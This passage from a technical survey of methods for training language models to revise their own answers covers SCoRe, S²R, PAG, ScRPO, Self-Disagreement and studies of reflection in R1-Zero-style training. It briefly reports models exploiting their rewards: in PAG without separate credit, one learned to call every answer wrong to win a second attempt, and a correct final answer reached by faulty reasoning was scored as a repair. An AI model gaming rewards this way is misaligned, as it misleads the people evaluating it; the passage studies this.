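| Fix rate | 9.7 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 32.1 |
| Harm rate | 30.0 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 5.8 |

The headline results are improvements in net gain of 15.6 points on MATH and 9.1 on HumanEval. They have very different sources:

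| Source of the improvement (points) | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| More wrong answers made right | 1.2 | 7.3 |
| Fewer right answers made wrong | 14.4 | 1.8 |
| Total | 15.6 | 9.1 |

On MATH, the model mainly learned to stop changing right answers to wrong ones. It corrected 23 wrong answers before training and 29 after. The wrong-to-right share slightly understates the progress, because the trained model had fewer wrong answers left to correct. At its old rate, it would have corrected about 19 of the 200 remaining wrong answers, so training added roughly 10 corrections, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

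On HumanEval, most of the improvement came from repair. The model fixed 25 of its 78 wrong programs, compared with 13 of 76 before training. Paired SFT had lowered the number of repairs. SCoRe repaired 60.6% of the programs written by PaLM 2, less than a percentage point more than paired SFT did. Its advantage was in repairing the model's own programs, as one would expect if the problem with paired SFT was distribution mismatch.

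However, the split between repairs and avoided losses depends on the prompt given to the untrained model. Kumar and colleagues also tested untrained models with Self-Refine, which has a model criticize its answer before rewriting it. On MATH, this changed 3.2% of answers from wrong to right and 4.2% from right to wrong, a net loss of only 1.0 point. SCoRe's net result was 5.4 points better, with 2.6 points coming from more repairs and 2.8 from fewer losses. Much of the 14.4-point improvement therefore came from undoing the damage caused by one particular review prompt.

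The choice of prompt also matters on HumanEval. Self-Refine corrected 9.8% of all programs, more than the standard prompt did, but it broke 11.0% by changing correct programs into wrong ones. SCoRe's improvement over Self-Refine is 13.4 points, 8.0 of which come from breaking fewer correct programs. SCoRe still had the highest wrong-to-right share on both benchmarks.

### What the repairs look like

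On the second attempt, SCoRe's models fixed many more answers than they broke (29 to 7 on MATH and 25 to 5 on HumanEval), so they did more than try each problem again with the same skill. They may have found their errors or worked more carefully the second time. The outputs don't always show which, because the second prompt called for only the final solution or program.

In one published example, the model had to find the remainder when (*n* + 2)(*n* + 4)(*n* + 6) is divided by 7, given that *n* leaves a remainder of 2. It first multiplied 4 × 6 × 8 to get 192, then gave the remainder as 1 instead of 3. In its second attempt, it replaced the 8 with its remainder, 1, before multiplying, which gave 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and the right answer. The model may have detected the mistake, or it may just have written out an extra step. Kumar and colleagues observed that a model trained with SCoRe often showed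 more steps in calculations at the second attempt, which made errors less likely.

The clearest repairs are in code. One task was to count the even and odd digits of a whole number. The first program converted each character of the number to a digit, which fails on the minus sign of a negative number. The second program removed the sign first but was otherwise the same. The task description included −12 as an example, so the model could have found the error by tracing its program on that input. Many HumanEval tasks include worked examples like this, which may help explain why SCoRe repaired more there than on MATH.

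A second attempt can also make new mistakes and still reach the right final answer. On a problem about a polynomial with whole-number roots, the first attempt answered 2 and the second gave the correct answer, 14. In one case, the second attempt used the roots −11, −3, −1, 1 and 3, whose product is −99, although its own equation required −33. It also gave the sum of seven other numbers as −11 when the sum is 1. The grader checked only the final answer, so it counted the second attempt as a repair.

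Kumar and colleagues report that the model occasionally corrected itself within a single attempt, though they did not train for this directly. On one problem, it had to find the smallest value of an expression. In its second attempt, the model first concluded that no minimum existed, then wrote that it had made an error, named the false assumption and reached the right answer, 9.

### Which parts of the method matter

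Kumar and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SCoRe and retrained the model on MATH. The table gives accuracy in percent and net gain in percentage points.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on a single attempt | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| No Stage I | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| No progress bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
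| STaR in place of REINFORCE in Stage II | 56.2 | 58.4 | +2.2 |
| No fresh first attempts by the current model | 60.4 | 60.6 | +0.2 |

The model trained on a single attempt never revised answers during training, but its net loss was still 8.8 points smaller than the untrained model's. More than half of SCoRe's 15.6-point improvement in net gain could therefore come from ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because a model that solves problems more reliably is less likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. SCoRe's net gain was another 6.8 points higher. But the single-attempt model gave better first answers than SCoRe, so SCoRe's lead in final accuracy was smaller. SCoRe reached 64.4% after two attempts, compared with 61.8% for the single-attempt model after one.

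Fresh first attempts seem to matter most. Without them, the net gain almost disappeared, even though training still included reinforcement learning, both stages and the bonus. This fits the fine-tuning result, where practice on stored mistakes didn't carry over to the model's own.

Removing either Stage I or the bonus cut the net gain roughly in half, a difference of 9 to 11 problems out of 500. Both parts probably help, but the experiment is too small to rank them. The results also don't report repaired and spoiled answers separately, so the bonus may have led to more repairs, fewer spoiled answers or both.

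### Revising or sampling more

A second attempt is about as long as an independent new answer. To find out which helps more, Kumar and colleagues gave the model a budget of up to 32 solutions per MATH problem and took the most common answer. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points with 32 independent solutions and by 10.5 points with 16 independent solutions that were each revised once.

This is better evidence for correction than a gain from one attempt to the next, because both methods had the same number of tries. It also differs from the result for the RISE models that learned without a teacher, which still did better with independent attempts. A tougher comparison would draw the 32 independent answers from the model trained on a single attempt, because that model had higher first-attempt accuracy than SCoRe. The budget is also measured in solutions rather than computation, and for each revision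 the model must read its first solution as well as the problem.

### More than one revision

When the MATH model made ten attempts instead of two, its accuracy rose only slightly after the second attempt and then leveled off. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the later attempts increasingly differ from what the model was trained on. The untrained model never did better than on its first attempt.

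Kumar and colleagues explained in the preprint that technical limits had kept them from training on more than one revision. For the published version, they trained the small open model Gemma 2 2B on three attempts. They split Stage I into two parts. The first improved the second attempt while keeping the first attempt close to the base model's. The second improved the third attempt while keeping the first two attempts close to where they had been. Stage II then trained all three attempts, with a bonus for improving on the previous attempt. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH.

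| Gemma 2 2B | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.0 |
| Stage I, first part | 17.6 | 20.0 | 19.8 |
| Stage I, second part | 16.6 | 18.4 | 23.2 |
| Stage II | 23.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the method extends to more attempts, and Stage I did train each new attempt as intended. But Stage II raised accuracy on the first attempt by 6.4 points and on the third by only 0.8, so the gain from revising twice shrank from 6.6 points to 1.0. The final model is more accurate at every attempt, but it is close to behavior collapse, despite the bonus meant to prevent it.

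Much of the third attempt's improvement during Stage I probably came from better problem-solving, which the model had learned to use only in that attempt. After Stage II, the first attempt was almost as accurate as the third had been. Skill at finding errors in earlier attempts would have helped little here, because a first attempt has nothing before it to check.

The gap after Stage II was somewhat larger on two other sets of math problems that the model hadn't trained on. Accuracy rose from 23.4% to 25.6% between the first and third attempts on Functional MATH, a variant of MATH, and from 3.9% to 5.7% on the much harder MathOdyssey. The untrained model's accuracy had fallen slightly on both sets when it revised its answers.

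### Untested conditions

The main results come from two Gemini models released in 2023 and 2024, both much weaker than current ones. Even after training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 200 MATH problems wrong. A model that solved nearly all of these problems would have few errors to practice correcting, so training it with SCoRe would require harder problems whose answers a program can still check.

The review prompt also limits what the results show. In both training and testing, the models received the same sentence suggesting that the solution may contain an error "because of lack of understanding of the question". A model could learn how often to change its answer in response to that sentence without getting better at judging its work in general. Kumar and colleagues didn't test whether the trained models would also catch errors without being asked to look, or keep a correct answer when someone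 argued against it.

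## Rewarding the decision to keep or change an answer

A model trained with SCoRe answers every problem twice, even when its first answer was right. During the second attempt it has to decide whether to change anything, but it never states that decision, so training can reward only the result. Several newer methods make the model write the decision down as a verdict on its own answer. The program that grades answers during training can then grade the verdicts too, but when the model is in use, it has only its own verdict to rely on.

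If a model revises only the answers it has judged wrong, its fix rate has two parts:

*fix rate = share of wrong answers flagged × share of flagged wrong answers then made right*

The harm rate can't exceed the share of right answers that the model mistakenly flags as wrong. Rewarding verdicts should therefore help a model find its errors and keep its right answers, but finding a better answer is a separate skill.

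### Alternating solutions and checks

In *S²R*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to check each solution as they write. If the model judges the solution to be right, it stops. Otherwise it solves the problem again.

Training started with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 to 4,600 examples per model. Each example contained up to three wrong solutions sampled from the model, then a right one, with a check after each. Examples included more wrong solutions when the problem was harder for the model. GPT-4 wrote the checks, and the researchers discarded any that misjudged whether the solution was right. As with masked retry data, the model learned to write the checks and the final solution but not the wrong solutions.

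Language models usually check an answer by solving the problem again, which can repeat the original mistake. Ma and colleagues compared this with checks that GPT-4 wrote under instructions not to re-solve the problem. With re-solving, Qwen2.5-Math 7B recognized 91.2% of its right first answers and 56.7% of its wrong ones. Without re-solving, it recognized 82.8% and 68.0%. They chose the method without re-solving because it was less biased toward approval, although its accuracy over all checks was only 61.6%, compared with 77.3% for re-solving. The 61.6% includes checks of later attempts and is lower than both figures for first answers, so the model must have judged its later attempts less accurately than its first.

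The next stage was reinforcement learning, in two versions. One gave the whole text a reward of 1 if the last solution was right and −1 if it was wrong. The other gave each solution and each verdict its own reward of 1 or −1, and didn't need a separate model to score the steps. It compared each solution or verdict only with others that had the same history of earlier rewards. For example, it compared a retry after a correctly flagged mistake only with other such retries.

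Ma and colleagues report that both versions of the reward raised the fix rate of Qwen2.5-Math 7B and lowered its harm rate. Separate rewards improved the accuracy of the model's verdicts more, but the simpler reward gave slightly better final answers. On MATH500, final-answer accuracy was 81.6% after fine-tuning, 83.4% with separate rewards and 84.4% with the simpler one. The trained models showed no sign of behavior collapse, since they still made more attempts on harder problems.

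The much larger rise from 51.0% to 81.6% during fine-tuning is weak evidence of self-correction. Fine-tuning the same starting model on the same number of long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview, a stronger reasoning model, raised its score to 80.2%.

### Revising only after a failed check

*PAG* has a model revise only the answers it judges wrong, and the method needs no written examples. Each answer or verdict earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the second answer also gets SCoRe's progress bonus.

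When the researchers made the model revise every answer, it soon stopped changing most of them. Making revision optional prevented this. One likely reason is that when revision is optional, most answers that reach a second attempt are wrong, so the model gets no reward for copying them.

The verdicts can also collapse, which is why the method credits each turn separately. Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model calls the answer right, it earns 0.7 on average and stops. If it calls the answer wrong, it earns only 0.3 on average for the verdict but gets a second attempt. If that attempt has a 60% chance of success and its reward counts toward the verdict, the average total is 0.9, before any bonus. The model therefore gains by giving the verdict that is less likely to be correct. In the experiment without separate credit, the model ended up calling every answer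 wrong.

The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent, averaged over 32 samples per problem, and the gain from revision in percentage points.

| Training | Qwen2.5 1.5B, first | Final | Gain | Llama 3 8B, first | Final | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.2 | 52.4 | −0.8 | 28.7 | 26.6 | −2.1 |
| One attempt | 61.6 | 62.4 | +0.8 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 0.0 |
| Two attempts, no verdict | 62.1 | 64.0 | +1.9 | 33.3 | 35.4 | +2.1 |
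| SCoRe | 61.9 | 63.9 | +2.0 | 32.0 | 35.2 | +3.2 |
| Self-rewarding correction | – | – | – | 25.0 | 29.4 | +4.4 |
| PAG | 62.2 | 65.2 | +3.0 | 35.1 | 36.7 | +1.6 |

Self-rewarding correction, a similar method by Xiong and colleagues (2025), also has the model judge its own answers, but it requires extensive supervised fine-tuning first. It had the largest gain from revision in the table, 4.4 points, but its final accuracy was lower than the first-answer accuracy of every other trained Llama model. Its scores come from its own paper, so differences in setup may explain part of the gap.

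PAG had the best final accuracy on both models. On Llama 3 8B, revision added 1.6 points with PAG and 3.2 with SCoRe, but PAG was still more accurate in the end because its first answers were better. The same was true of Qwen2.5 7B on average across four mathematics benchmarks.

The verdicts improved far more than the answers did. On MATH500, the trained Qwen2.5 7B recognized 94.2% of its right answers and 76.4% of its wrong ones, up from 57.8% and 14.3%. Poor judgment alone can't explain the low starting figures, because flipping a coin would get half of each. The untrained model probably often failed to give a readable verdict, so part of the improvement came from learning the format.

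These figures also put bounds on how many errors the model repaired. It got 80.3% of problems right at first. It then flagged wrong answers on about 15.1% of all problems and mistakenly flagged right answers on about 4.7%. Revision raised accuracy by 2.0 points, so the model repaired 2.0% of all problems if it spoiled none of the right answers it flagged, and 6.7% if it spoiled all of them. It therefore repaired between 10% and 34% of all its initial errors (its fix rate) and between 13% and 44% of the errors it had flagged, which means that by then it had more trouble repairing errors than finding them.

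### Crediting the reflection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, rewarded the model's explanation of its mistake. Their method alternates between ordinary training and practice on errors:

1. The model trains on mathematics problems with GRPO, writing 12 answers to each.
2. A program keeps the problems that it solved between 33% and 66% of the time, and puts its wrong answers to them in a pool.
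3. After every five rounds, the model gets these problems back with its wrong solutions. The prompt tells it that it failed and asks for an analysis of the mistake, then a corrected solution.
4. If the corrected solution is right, training makes the analysis more likely. It doesn't directly change how the model writes the solution.

The aim is to teach the model which kinds of analysis lead to a successful correction. Because the model is told in the prompt that the solution is wrong, it gets no practice deciding whether to revise.

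During training, the share of pooled errors that the model corrected rose from 8.4% to a peak of 19.0% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B, and from 15.2% to 31.9% for the 7B version. Some of this increase could come from the ordinary training in between. Even the peak rates are surprisingly low, given that the pool contains only problems the model solves at least a third of the time when it starts fresh. A new attempt without the wrong solution would probably have succeeded more often. Reading its own failed solution may have led the model back to the same mistake.

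Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose from 58.8% to 64.8% for the smaller model and from 74.6% to 77.8% for the larger. GRPO alone reached 62.5% and 76.4%. Much of the lead over GRPO seems to come from the choice of problems, because accuracy fell by 1.1 and 1.2 points when Li and colleagues removed the difficulty filter. Without the filter, the larger model's lead over GRPO was only 0.2 points.

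### Arguing against one's own answer

A model that checks its own answer may simply approve it. Abbasloo and Cheng therefore made the model argue against every answer, in a method they call Self-Disagreement. In a separate context, the model writes a counter-argument and proposes another answer, even if the first answer looks correct. It never sees the reference answer. It then returns to its original role, decides whether the counter-argument's answer is right, and gives a final answer.

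Training doesn't reward the counter-argument, so the model has no incentive to write weak objections that are easy to dismiss. A right first answer earns 1 and a right final answer earns 1, or 2 if both the first answer and the counter-argument were wrong. There is a fine of 0.5 for giving up a right answer and another of 0.5 for refusing a valid objection. These are the totals for the cases in which at least one side was wrong:

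| First answer | Counter-argument | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

A correct verdict adds 0.4 points. The model scores 1.5 points less for giving up a right answer than for keeping it, and 1.5 points less for refusing a valid objection than for accepting it. Penalizing both mistakes equally matters because penalizing only the first would teach the model to be stubborn.

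Abbasloo and Cheng trained Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on questions that the untrained model sometimes got right. They also trained models with SCoRe on the same data. They then had every model argue against its own answers on nine benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training | Qwen3 8B, first | Final | Gemma 2 9B, first | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 50.0 | 27.0 | 19.9 |
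| SCoRe | 55.3 | 53.2 | 32.9 | 31.5 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6 | 55.9 | 36.9 | 37.8 |

Self-Disagreement raised final accuracy by 5.9 points on Qwen3 and 17.9 on Gemma 2. But the trained models' final answers were only 0.3 and 0.9 points more accurate than their first answers. Nearly all of the improvement came from giving better first answers and no longer losing accuracy during the argument.

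A more direct test of what the models learned used 327 questions and 17 challengers, most of them other language models. The trained models gave up far fewer right answers but rejected many more valid objections. Before training, Qwen3 kept a right answer against a wrong counter-argument 53.3% of the time and accepted a right counter-argument to a wrong answer 84.1% of the time. After training with Self-Disagreement, these figures were 88.9% and 53.3%. For Gemma 2, they went from 25.1% and 93.2% to 89.5% and 55.4%.

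When both the first answer and the counter-argument were wrong, the model had to find the right answer itself. Qwen3 did so 3.5% of the time before training and 4.3% after. For Gemma 2, the rate fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, perhaps because the questions it still got wrong were harder. The models learned to choose between two given answers, but doubling the reward for this case did almost nothing to help them find the right answer when both were wrong.

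The trained models became better at choosing when to keep an answer and when to change it, which greater stubbornness alone wouldn't explain. Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the same first answers and counter-arguments, then averaged how often it kept its answer when that was correct and how often it yielded when that was correct. Self-Disagreement raised this average from 68.7% to 73.8% on Qwen3 and from 59.0% to 76.2% on Gemma 2. When told to keep their answers unless the objection was proved beyond doubt, the untrained models reached only 70.3% on Qwen3 and 61.5% on Gemma 2.

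The reward for the verdict contributed less than the method's design suggests. When Qwen3 had to give a verdict but received no reward for it, its average was 74.6%, slightly higher than with the full reward. Rewarding verdicts made the model keep its answer more often. However, the odds ratio, another measure of its choices, was better with the full reward. The content of the counter-arguments mattered more. When the researchers replaced each one with a fixed passage of vague criticism, the gain in final accuracy on the nine benchmarks fell from 5.9 points to 2.7.

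### SCoRe under a counter-argument

The retrained SCoRe models gave better first answers than the untrained ones, by 2.0 points on Qwen3 and 5.9 on Gemma 2. To test whether they also judged objections better, Abbasloo and Cheng gave every model the untrained model's first answers, along with objections written by Gemini 3.8 Flash or Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often each model kept the given answer when it was right and the objection was wrong, and how often it changed the answer when it was wrong and the objection was right.

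| Model and challenger | Untrained: held / yielded (%) | SCoRe: held / yielded (%) | Self-Disagreement: held / yielded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Gemini | 30.6 / 97.0 | 26.9 / 98.4 | 78.0 / 73.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, Claude | 23.8 / 90.6 | 24.6 / 91.7 | 62.6 / 70.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemini | 7.2 / 98.5 | 7.9 / 98.1 | 63.1 / 75.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Claude | 6.7 / 94.8 | 10.0 / 94.8 | 44.8 / 80.3 |

When someone objected to their answers, models trained with SCoRe kept or changed them much as models without that training did. The training gave the models practice at revising answers and improved their first answers, but it did not make them better at judging someone else's objection. Developers can't assume that SCoRe will make a model stand by its right answers when users argue.

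The test is much weaker evidence of how well SCoRe teaches self-correction. Self-Disagreement had trained on this situation with the same prompt, while SCoRe's models had never trained on counter-arguments. They also had to defend answers written by the untrained model, and a counter-argument that proposes a specific answer is very different from a sentence suggesting that there might be an error. Abbasloo and Cheng did check whether the unfamiliar request for a verdict hurt the models trained on other objectives. Without it, those models did worse on Qwen3 and no better on Gemma 2.

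SCoRe training also lasted only 250 steps for Qwen3 and 100 for Gemma 2, on a few hundred selected questions, which is far less than in Kumar and colleagues' own experiments. A fuller comparison would also test both methods with SCoRe's own review prompt and count how many wrong answers each method corrected and how many right answers it spoiled.

### Correction in a weaker language

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good judgments and corrections only if the model sometimes produces them. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this problem in models that reason much better in English than in Korean. When prompted to correct students' wrong solutions, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 67.8% of the time in English and 34.7% in Korean.

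The researchers trained three models with GRPO, rewarding right final answers and the correct format. For each model, they then collected 100 problems it had originally got wrong from each of two Korean benchmarks, and gave the trained model these problems with the wrong solutions. The table shows the percentage each model corrected, with and without fine-tuning a small part of it before reinforcement learning.

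| Model | Korean benchmark | Reinforcement learning only | Fine-tuning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 4 | 60 |
| | MATH | 6 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 7 | 53 |
| | MATH | 10 | 70 |
| Qwen3 8B | GSM8K | 2 | 4 |
| | MATH | 29 | 68 |

The fine-tuning changed only about 100 neurons that are important for processing Korean, all in the model's early layers. Kim and colleagues argue that these layers convert Korean input into a form close to English, in which the model then reasons, but that the conversion works poorly for mathematics. When they switched off 100 of these neurons in Llama, its success at correcting the students' solutions in Korean fell from 34.7% to 8.8%. Switching off 100 random neurons made almost no difference.

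They conclude that the models could already correct mistakes but couldn't apply this ability to Korean. A simpler explanation is that the models could also have learned to correct mistakes from the fine-tuning data. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 wrote this data as worked self-corrections that move from English to a mixture of English and Korean, and then to Korean, so it demonstrated correction as well as providing practice in Korean. Fine-tuning on self-corrections only in English, followed by the same reinforcement learning, would help separate the two explanations.

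One result fits neither explanation. Even with fine-tuning, Qwen3 8B corrected only 4% of its GSM8K errors. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model solves most GSM8K problems without needing to revise, but the test consisted entirely of problems it had got wrong.

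## What ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers teaches

SCoRe and the methods that followed it build a second attempt or a verdict into training, while plain RLVR includes neither. Its reward for correct final answers does not require checking or backtracking, yet both can become more frequent during training.

### How the reward reaches the checks

The Chinese company DeepSeek published the first detailed account of this effect in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, starting from a base model, which has only been pretrained. It skipped supervised fine-tuning because it suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An answer could earn one reward for being correct and an equal reward for keeping the reasoning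 and the answer in separate marked sections.

The training method was GRPO, which gives each of the 16 answers to a question an advantage:

*advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards*

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so training makes all the text of a right answer more likely, including any checks in it. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and 4 are right. Each right answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If three of the right answers and five of the wrong ones contain a recheck, the total advantage for rechecking is 3 × 1.73 − 5 × 0.58, or about +2.3, and the model will recheck more often.

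Reinforcement learning on final answers strengthens useful corrections, because a recheck that repairs an error can turn a wrong answer into a right one. But it gives the same credit to a recheck that only confirms a right answer. Without a penalty for length, adding such a recheck doesn't lower the model's reward.

### Longer answers and the word "wait"

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, while its answers grew steadily longer. DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that they became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was rare early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

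These counts are weak evidence of self-correction. Longer answers contain more words of every kind, and the list also includes "but" and "however". The spikes in "wait" came around step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which made the average length jump.

The best-known example is no clearer. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as the model learning to rethink. But the algebra before that line is correct, and the model then starts again by squaring both sides, just as it had the first time. DeepSeek left out some lines, which may have contained an error, but the excerpt doesn't show the model correcting one.

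Answers can also get longer because the usual form of GRPO divides each answer's effect on training by its length, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Each token in a wrong answer of 4,000 tokens gets a quarter of the penalty it would get in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens, so training favors long wrong answers over short ones. When the researchers removed this division and the division by the standard deviation, wrong answers stopped getting longer, and the model reasoned about as well as before. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't include the division by length, so it is unclear how much this bias contributed to the growth in R1-Zero's answers.

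### What base models already write

Liu and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning had created the reflective passages. They gave 500 MATH questions to six base models, including DeepSeek's base model for R1-Zero, and nearly all the models produced such passages. In a problem about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek's base model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." before giving a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers with reflection weren't necessarily more accurate. This doesn't prove that reflection is useless, because a model may reflect more on harder problems.

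*Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) is a much larger study of the word "wait". It covers 18 cases in which developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that almost never used the word. Accuracy on MATH500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" remained almost absent. Other openings, such as "hmm" or "let me check", didn't take its place. The table includes the one exception, General-Reasoner, and two models trained from bases that already used the word.

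| Model after reinforcement learning | MATH500 before → after (%) | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | 10.8 → 91.4 | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 16.9 → 76.0 | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner Qwen3 4B | 71.2 → 79.0 | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| OLMo-3 7B RL-Zero | 52.3 → 84.9 | 5.07 → 12.68 |
| MiMo 7B RL-Zero | 65.8 → 76.4 | 4.95 → 6.62 |

Some of these gains probably come from learning the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math 7B started at 16.9% here, but Liu and colleagues got 69.0% from the same base model on MATH500 by giving it the question without a template. Even so, the table shows that a model can improve a great deal without writing visible reflections.

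Models usually learned to write "wait" from their training data. In OLMo-3, an open model whose developers released its intermediate versions, the word appeared about 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens after the first stage of pretraining. The rate rose to 4.03 after a mid-training stage that included written reasoning. Of 14 models whose base versions did not use the word, 13 adopted it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning could then multiply its frequency, though not with every training recipe.

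Models that wrote "wait" more often did not always correct more mistakes. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 36 times in one solution, including the line "Wait, 2 is 2/1." Its rate of using the word rose from 4.62 to 17.10 on the grade-school problems of GSM8K, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on the much harder AIME 2024. In three of the four Qwen3.5 models of 2026, the frequency of "wait" and accuracy moved in opposite directions. Training after the base stage made "wait" less frequent in the 2B model while accuracy rose from 74.5% to 76.8%, and more frequent in the 4B model while accuracy fell from 89.6% to 88.2%.

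The habits a model has before reinforcement learning can affect what the training achieves. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) examines four of them: checking results, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backward from the goal. Models that already had these habits had an advantage in reinforcement learning, and a small amount of fine-tuning on the habits led to significant gains in models that had lacked them. The paper concludes that the habits help cause the improvement. Cai and colleagues' results on Countdown are consistent with this. Reinforcement learning worked much better there when the earlier examples contained a backtrack.

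This is consistent with the 17 models that improved without "wait". Training can raise accuracy by making ordinary steps more reliable, and backtracking may matter more on some tasks than on others. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* predicts that the habits training strengthens will depend heavily on the task.

### What happens after the first answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer in their chain of thought and then keep going. *First Try Matters*, published in October 2025, measures what this extra text achieves in eight models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Some learned through reinforcement learning and others through fine-tuning on a stronger model's output. Each wrote 3,427 solutions to problems from five mathematics benchmarks. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample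 of 426 marks. The study counts everything after the first candidate answer as reflection.

More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised average accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

The 2% figure understates how well the models corrected themselves, because most reflections followed an answer that was already right. Dividing the net gain by the percentage of first answers that were wrong is more informative. The result, net repair, is the share of errors fixed minus any right answers lost, so the true fix rate is at least as high. Averaged over the five benchmarks, net repair ranges from about 7% to 19% across the models. The table shows accuracy and net repair for two of them, in percent.

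| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B: first → final | Net repair | DeepSeek-R1-0528: first → final | Net repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 81.7 → 82.1 | 2 | 89.6 → 90.0 | 4 |
| AIME 2025 | 67.9 → 70.8 | 9 | 85.8 → 86.2 | 3 |
| AMC | 91.6 → 92.8 | 14 | 96.4 → 95.8 | −17 |
| Olympiad Bench | 72.7 → 80.3 | 28 | 78.4 → 82.6 | 19 |
| MATH500 | 92.2 → 97.4 | 67 | 95.2 → 98.4 | 67 |

Two-thirds is a high repair rate for MATH500, but many of those repairs may not be corrections of reasoning. Answers on AIME are whole numbers, while MATH500 and Olympiad Bench also ask for fractions, formulas and other expressions. A first candidate counts as an error if it is in the wrong form or if the marking model copied it incorrectly. There are so few wrong first answers on MATH500 that even a small number of such cases would noticeably affect the rate.

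Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*. They examined what DeepSeek-R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ, did after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1's checks fixed only five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ's checks fixed none and made three right answers wrong. Most of the checks repeated the earlier reasoning and added little.

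Models also tended to reflect more on easier problems, where they had fewer mistakes to correct. In *First Try Matters*, Magistral Small wrote an average of 9.3 candidate answers per solution on MATH500 but only 3.9 on the harder AIME 2024.

If most reflection only confirms an answer, removing it should do little harm. *First Try Matters* stopped Qwen3 8B at its first candidate answer, which reduced token use by 29.9% and accuracy by 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points that the paper had attributed to reflection. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) made a more selective cut in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*. They noticed that models gave the first word of a reflection a lower probability when the reflection went on to confirm earlier steps, so they blocked "wait" whenever its probability was low. Across five models, this shortened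 the output by 8.4% to 18.7% with almost no change in accuracy. The models could still write "wait" when its probability was high, so this result is weak evidence about the value of those reflections.

### What training on reflection changes

Training on examples with more reflection produces better models, which seems odd if reflection rarely fixes mistakes. *First Try Matters* tests this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on six sets of solutions, each cut off after a different number of candidate answers, from one to six. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the sets with longer solutions contained fewer problems.

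Models trained on Qwen3 8B solutions with six candidate answers scored 4.05 points higher on average than models trained on solutions with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and reflection for 0.3. With solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 3.8 points, of which reflection contributed 1.15. The paper suggests that longer solutions help the model on its first try by showing several ways to solve the same problem. However, these examples were a poor test of whether models can learn to repair mistakes. The researchers had chosen solutions in which the right answer appeared more than six times, so most of the added reflections probably confirmed it.

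A second experiment tested repair directly. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers collected two solutions by Qwen3 8B, one in which a wrong candidate was corrected and one in which every candidate was right. They then varied the share of problems whose training example included the correction. The table's repair columns give the chance that the candidate after a wrong one is right. All figures are percentages.

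| Problems with a corrective example | Llama 3.1 8B: accuracy | Repair | Qwen2.5 7B: accuracy | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.9 | 5.0 | 44.1 | 4.1 |
| 25 | 26.2 | 5.9 | 44.8 | 4.6 |
| 50 | 27.3 | 5.8 | 43.1 | 4.5 |
| 75 | 25.6 | 5.0 | 44.4 | 4.3 |
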